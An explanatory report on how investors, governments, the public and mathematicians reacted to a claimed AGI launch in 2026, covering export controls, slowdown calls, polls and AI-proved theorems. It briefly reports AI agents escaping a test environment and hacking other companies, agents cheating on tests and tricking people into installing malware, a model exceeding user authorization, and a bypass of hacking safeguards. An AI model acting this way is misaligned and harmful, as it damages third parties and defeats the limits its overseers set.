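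Evidence may matter less to investors than being able to name the companies that would be hurt. Anyone could download R1 or read what Anthropic's plug-ins did, while most people could not try Astra on launch day. But shares also fell in response to Citrini, which offered no new evidence.

Investors could have sold even if they thought Citrini's scenario was unlikely. Suppose American Express would be worth 60% less in that scenario. Even if the memo caused the whole 7.2% fall in its shares, investors need only have raised their estimate of the scenario's probability by 12 percentage points. DeepSeek's cost figures came mostly from the company itself, but investors largely accepted them. The figures surprised investors because they contradicted the main reason for owning Nvidia. The plug-ins were less surprising, but they gave investors who were already vaguely worried a list of products at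 risk.

Shareholders could act on all of this within minutes. An editor at Westlaw or a COBOL programmer at IBM had the same news and far more to lose, but could not change careers that quickly.

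## What governments did in the weeks after the Astra launch

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models because it feared they could help hackers. It gave no such order for Astra in September, and the politicians who called for action on AI that autumn generally gave reasons other than the claim that AGI had arrived.

### Warnings before the launch

Many politicians were worried about AI well before September, mostly because of what developers had disclosed about their own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the main disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic said its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and said Claude now wrote more than 80%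 of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing "automated AI development", in which AI systems design their own successors. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

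The signers asked for government help because they thought no company could realistically slow down alone. A company that does so loses customers and investors and still faces the risks its competitors create. Every company may therefore keep racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the statement and that he had discussed the need for slower development with White House officials.

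On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to demand a pause. Sanders (2026) cited the July breach and the first use of AI to create new viruses, and threatened that the Senate would act if the companies did not. He also reminded them of their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The reminder was timely for OpenAI, which had said three days earlier that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level. It applied less to Anthropic, which had rolled back its promise in February, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

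### Calls to slow down, and Trump's answer

On 3 September, the day Astra launched, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on developers to agree on a slower pace and let third parties verify it. They had sponsored what they considered the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) was a response to reports of AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It mentioned neither AGI nor Astra. The legislators appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

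At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina that week, Huang warned that the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind, and many ministers nodded, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman told the ministers that people, not AI, should run the future. He told Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon.

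The following week Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the industry's call for a slowdown came after this warning.

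That call came on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk also agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman said he was concerned that capabilities might "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". Astra probably contributed to that concern, since Pachocki had called for caution soon after its launch, but people could share the concern without considering Astra AGI.

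President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". He added that "whoever wins with AI wins". On Monday he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance accepted that there were risks, but said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

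Vance had some reason for suspicion, since rules that large companies can easily afford to follow may keep smaller competitors out. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggested that the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. But Coxon had given up his job, and OpenAI said it would put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. These were large sacrifices to make just for publicity, although a company may have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

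Trump could make the same argument while accepting that AGI had arrived. To a president who believes that the winner of the AI race gains a decisive advantage, a credible announcement of AGI makes slowing down look even more dangerous. AGI could therefore make governments less willing to slow down, rather than persuading them to be careful as some people hope.

Congress was also unlikely to impose a slowdown quickly. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called for "decisive action" to slow development and cited the chief executives' own words. But the Democrats could not schedule votes, and lawmakers were returning only for a short session before the November elections. Earlier that month, Altman had complained that Congress still had not passed the basic framework he had expected when he testified in 2023. He blamed the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress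 to do "big things". The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects, but the new Congress would not meet until January.

### The antitrust suit and a cancelled release

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement.

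American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap work would endanger the public. The subscribers would still have to show that the companies had made an agreement, and similar statements by several chief executives on the same day may not be enough. A detailed plan to slow down together would be much easier to attack in court, which is why Amodei wanted a waiver. Altman argued that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

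On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer Astra model. The company said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it did not reliably keep to what its users had allowed it to do (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This was the most concrete restraint on a model that month, but OpenAI imposed it on itself, and a system far short of AGI could have the same fault.

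### Diplomacy from September to December

Trump was more open to limits when he could negotiate them with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump met President Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

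Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Whether or not Astra was AGI, an unwritten promise is hard to enforce, but a channel for incidents could be useful even between governments that distrust each other.

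On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

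The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a more specific reason on 30 November, warning that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incidents and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The employees had expressed the same concern about automated AI research in July. An AGI could presumably do AI research, but a system could also become very good at AI research while remaining poor at much other work. Burnham's fear could therefore come true before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

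### The two models that Washington did restrict

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

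The government was concerned about hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

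Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. When it later tested this, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight of the other models it tried could match the most worrying result, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 alone could have achieved little. The government could still reasonably have worried that one gap in the safeguards meant there were worse ones, given how capable the underlying model was.

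The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. By then it had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

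### An uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and believed this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

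The letter became public on 16 June. It relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence rule fits badly, because the order covered foreigners from every country and did not specify what military use it was meant to prevent.

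A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This would probably cover a foreign employee who can see a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. But an ordinary user only sends a question and gets an answer, and the weights never leave the company's computers. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release.

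The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough. A skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests treating dangerous answers themselves as controlled technology instead. That could justify blocking particular answers, but the letter covered whole models. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

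Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic says researchers from that centre considered both the company's old safeguards and its new ones extraordinarily strong. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies.

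### How Astra's review differed

Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order does not authorise the government to require a licence or approval before release.

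OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of this approach. In June the White House asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first because of its "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but Altman told employees that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term.

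| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Required a licence for foreign users | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | Reviewed the model before release |
| Legal force | Binding order | Informal request | Voluntary review |
| Main concern | A way around safeguards against hacking | Hacking ability similar to Mythos | Hacking ability |
| Result | Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days | Limited release at first | No changes requested, according to Brockman |

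Brockman presented the lack of requested changes as reassuring. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) objected that the launch did not need government approval. That is true under the order, but the review was less voluntary than it looked. In July Kessler had said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not cooperate. OpenAI had seen what happened to Fable 5 three months before Astra's launch, so it had a strong reason to cooperate and to fix anything that worried officials.

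OpenAI had also dealt with much of the problem itself. It delayed Astra in August, told the White House about the delay, and blocked the most advanced hacking abilities in the versions it released. Outsiders cannot tell how much the government's review added, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework.

### Emergency powers in the United States, Europe and China

The American government could send OpenAI the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, and the company would probably have to obey long before a court decided whether the letter was lawful. It could also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use mainly for sanctions. But that law protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. A third option is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in a 2023 order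 to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act is better suited to demanding information or priority for government contracts than to shutting down a model.

The European Union has clearer rules under its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are inadequate or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a risk. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An announcement of AGI would not be enough to trigger an evaluation, though it might well prompt the scientists to examine the model. Astra did not need the Commission's approval before its release.

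China has more control before a release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and they can have foreign services blocked. But the rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

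The European powers also mainly cover models on the market, which is a serious limitation if the developer of the first AGI doesn't release it. The American export rules may reach further, since a foreign employee with access to the weights could need a licence. But using the rules this way could backfire. Rozenshtein warned that the order against Anthropic might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

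### Whether an announcement should be enough

The best argument for acting on an announcement is that a government may not have time to wait for proof. A company's executives know more about their models than outsiders do, so a sincere claim of AGI is at least some evidence of unusual capability. A few months of debate could do serious harm if a model can help design a better one, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have been stolen or published.

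But companies could easily avoid a power that applies whenever they announce AGI by not using the term. Brockman had already left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified. Companies would have a new reason to keep quiet about their strongest models, and governments would lose some of the warning they now get. A competitor could also exaggerate claims about someone else's model. With no agreed test for AGI, officials could easily favour some companies over others. Amodei wrote in June that governments should be able to block models that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, but he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Days later the government restricted his company's models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

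How drastic the action is also matters. Suppose a short suspension costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion if one were coming. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. An inspection that costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of catching the problem in time is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. An announcement that experts doubt could therefore justify the inspection but not the suspension.

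American officials had already tested Astra when Brockman spoke, so they had less reason than almost anyone to be surprised. Hardly any politician said publicly whether they believed him. Governments had more power to act than investors or workers did, but the powers they had used concerned hacking. To respond to AGI itself, a government would first have to decide what to look for, and then get access to models that companies had not released.

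## What the public thought before and after September 2026

The autumn polls give no good evidence that the Astra claim changed public opinion of AI. Americans had turned against AI well before September, and other alarming news had come out by the time pollsters surveyed them again.

### Opinion before the launch

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults. In the same poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rushing to stay ahead of countries like China.

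Few people treated any of this as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% both thought it likely and made AI a priority.

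### The autumn polls

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. Quinnipiac published its new results on 30 September under almost the same title as in March. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults interviewed on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

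| Pollster | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | How big is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Public First | Pause AI development, or continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| CBS News | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most people worry that they will |
| YouGov | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
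| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Quinnipiac University | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Of these questions, only the one about daily life has a recent earlier figure for comparison, and the answer hardly changed, from 55% in March to 53%. If both samples had a margin of error of about 3.3 points, the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. The Astra claim could therefore have had a small effect, but nothing like the 11-point rise of the previous year. The 73% worried about human survival are not comparable with the 80% who were concerned about AI in March, because the March question was about AI in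 general.

Other pollsters did report growing worry. Reuters headlined its story on a Reuters/Ipsos poll *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), and more than half of respondents thought slowing AI down would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). These results don't necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's, because someone can become more afraid that AI will escape human control without changing their mind about how it affects their daily life.

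The wording also affects how frightened people seem. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with. In the Public First poll, "almost certain" might mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or only that it almost certainly *could*. Support for a halt depends on the alternatives offered. When Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.

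### Other news, and a question nobody asked

Public First began its interviews ten days after the Astra launch and one day after the heads of the biggest AI developers had endorsed a slowdown. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) discussed the poll in the context of the endorsement and the resignation, and did not mention the AGI claim. Quinnipiac likewise introduced its results with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

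Opinion in Britain seems to have moved for similar reasons. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to a week of warnings about the technology's risks. The warnings are therefore a better explanation than the AGI claim for any rise in worry, though the two are hard to separate completely because Astra's abilities were one reason for the warnings. A pollster could have come closer to separating them by asking the same question on 1 September and again on 8 September, but Our World in Data points out that comparable data on AI opinion are rare even over years.

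No pollster appears to have asked whether people had heard Brockman's claim or believed it. The nearest evidence is about trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and only 26% put the warnings down to marketing. People may be more likely to believe a company when it warns about its product than when it praises it. If so, a bare claim of AGI from OpenAI would have persuaded few of them.

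Party loyalty explains some of the longer trend. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of people worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. A Republican president who championed AI took office in between, which seems a likelier cause of these shifts than anything the models did.

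### What people did

The protests were small. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) included a photo of a few people holding signs outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. There is no sign that the Astra claim led anyone to hoard food or empty a bank account.

Opposition to data centres was much more widespread, and people had practical reasons for it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Unlike the arrival of AGI, a planned data centre also gave people something nearby to campaign against.

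People often worry about AI and use it anyway. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a science teacher in Utah who regularly used AI to prepare assignments but was deeply concerned about its effects on children. Use may have fallen even before the September announcement. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, and the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Quinnipiac had earlier found use rising, with the share who had never used AI tools falling from 33% to 27% in the year to March.

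### Why panic is rare

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who helped to found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, spent decades looking for stampedes in disasters and seldom found them, although disaster films usually include one and officials often expect one. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) he described panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people disregard everyone else. He argued that people panic only when they think they may soon be trapped, feel powerless to deal with the danger, and feel that nobody else will help them, all at the same time.

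The word "may" matters because someone who sees the last exit closing might trample a stranger to reach it, while miners trapped behind a rockfall rarely panic, since they have nowhere to run. The third condition is also unusual, because most people in a disaster are with family, colleagues or neighbours, and they tend to stay with them and help. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers, made this point about the attack on the World Trade Center in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). People went down the stairs in a mostly orderly way, and about 99% of those below the floors the planes hit survived.

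Clarke and Caron Chess later argued that those in charge are often the people most likely to panic. Officials who expect the public to panic hold back information, and the public then has good reason to distrust them. A government that learned of AGI early might be tempted to make the same mistake.

Quarantelli's definition of panic covers flight, so this research leaves out bank runs and empty shelves, a limitation that people who call panic a myth tend to overlook. Both can happen without anyone losing self-control. Suppose households normally buy a week's groceries every week, and one week a third of them buy three extra weeks' worth. Sales double and the shops run out, although each family has acted fairly sensibly. Shoppers in many countries did this with toilet paper in March 2020. In a bank run, withdrawing your money early is the safe choice if you expect others to do it. Customers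 of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023.

### The 1938 broadcast

The most famous example of mass panic is the reaction to a radio play. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, partly as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported the next morning that terrified listeners had fled their homes.

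The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that six million people listened. A poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast suggested that 28% of listeners took the play for news, and that 70% of those were frightened or disturbed. That gives about 1.2 million frightened or disturbed listeners (6 million × 0.28 × 0.70).

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow rebutted this account in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013). A ratings service had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. By the time of Cantril's poll, people had had weeks to read about the supposed panic, which could have affected what they remembered. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make radio look irresponsible. Even if 1.2 million people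 were frightened, it doesn't follow that they all ran into the street.

For *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners had sent to Welles and to the broadcasting regulator. He found that plenty of listeners had been badly scared but few had fled. Many telephoned relatives, the police or a newspaper, which was a reasonable way to check whether the Martian invasion was real.

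A later version, broadcast by Radio Quito in Ecuador in February 1949, ended much worse. It drove frightened people into the streets, and when the station admitted that the invasion was fiction, a crowd set fire to its building and several people died. Anger at the deception led to these deaths, and a company that falsely announced AGI might also face such anger, though presumably in a milder form.

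### A danger with no location

Radiation is a closer comparison with AI than fires or floods, because nobody can see it, while fires and floods are in particular places that people can leave. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, far more than he had advised, but there was no stampede. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, scrap dealers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its radioactive contents. About 112,000 people went to be checked, and doctors found contamination in 249.

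In both cases, more people took sensible precautions than the authorities had planned for. But people could drive away from Three Mile Island, and a Geiger counter could reassure a worried family in Goiânia. An AGI would run in many data centres at once, and nobody could test whether a particular person was safe from it. The findings on flight probably carry over, since people have nowhere to flee to and no exit that is about to close. Of Quarantelli's conditions, only powerlessness clearly applies. A truck driver in Minnesota sounded more resigned than panicked, telling Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

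A run on something scarce is a more realistic danger. It would require a specific fear, such as a rumour that a new model could break into bank accounts, and people would have to benefit from acting first. The announcement of AGI alone doesn't give depositors a reason to withdraw their money, but a week of failed card payments afterwards might.

A credible announcement of AGI would probably surprise the public more than the people building AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said earlier in 2026 that such AI was close, while half of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Even people who were worried about AI in September may have thought they had years to prepare.

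## Mathematicians in autumn 2026, and what workers do when AI can do their job

In autumn 2026, research mathematicians had much clearer evidence of what AI could do than the public did. Within eleven weeks, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had considered among the hardest in their field, and anyone who doubted the most famous result could check it by computer.

### The results, and how far people believed them

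The first big shock came on 8 September, when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), they came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had accompanying material in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two used the same construction.

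On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. He released 17 million lines of Lean but did not publish an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers the next day.

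This made the proof far more credible than the Astra claim, because nobody had to trust Anthropic or agree on a definition. It also surprised people. About a month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had guessed that humans and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050, according to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

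The mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). If he is right, a result in one subject convinced experts of something that Brockman's slogan had not, even though Alpöge announced a theorem, not AGI.

### A divided profession

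Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and their own. They argued that mathematics exists to give people insight as well as answers, and that mass-produced proofs endanger the culture that provides both. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. Tao was among the medallists, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

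The same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which they had been planning before the Navier–Stokes news. AHM's *Statements* (2026) called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. On the day of the Riemann announcement, AHM (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The independent checks a day later largely resolved the doubt about correctness, but did not address the objection that no human understood the proof.

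*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), made more practical recommendations, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. On 29 September, the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It asked any that continued to publish their prompts and costs, disclose how many similar problems their models had failed to solve, and pay for the work of understanding the results. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later. The association accused OpenAI of claiming the advisory group's authority while ignoring its main request.

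Other mathematicians were more welcoming. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who is launching a journal for AI-assisted mathematics, called the Riemann proof a good omen. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford professor András Juhász admits he fears for his job but argues that mathematicians should not preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. Another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, had already announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

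Juhász is right that a profession's habits are a poor reason to leave a question unanswered, but his argument does not address how a 27-year-old can earn a living. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career", though people at an earlier stage had much more to lose.

### The early-career survey

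Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed early-career mathematicians about AI. The survey began as a questionnaire for their own department and spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly American. They published the answers of 268 graduate students and postdocs on 29 October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026).

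About 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research. According to *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026), 76% expected tenure-track jobs to become harder to get, and 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8% had already decided to do so.

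Participation was voluntary, and people upset about AI had more reason to answer. Even if they were twice as likely as everyone else to respond, the true share whose chance of staying had fallen would still be about 54%. A more serious limitation is that respondents gave only the direction of the change, not its size, so somebody whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as somebody who has nearly given up. Nearly all the answers came in before the October release, and all of them before the Riemann proof, so the survey shows how young mathematicians felt after the first of the three shocks.

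Many mathematicians were using AI anyway. About 55% of those who had tried it for research disliked it, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on one. They seem to have feared falling behind colleagues who used it. Some had also stopped discussing unfinished work. One described a visitor who learned about a problem a research group had struggled with for months and agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-written proof.

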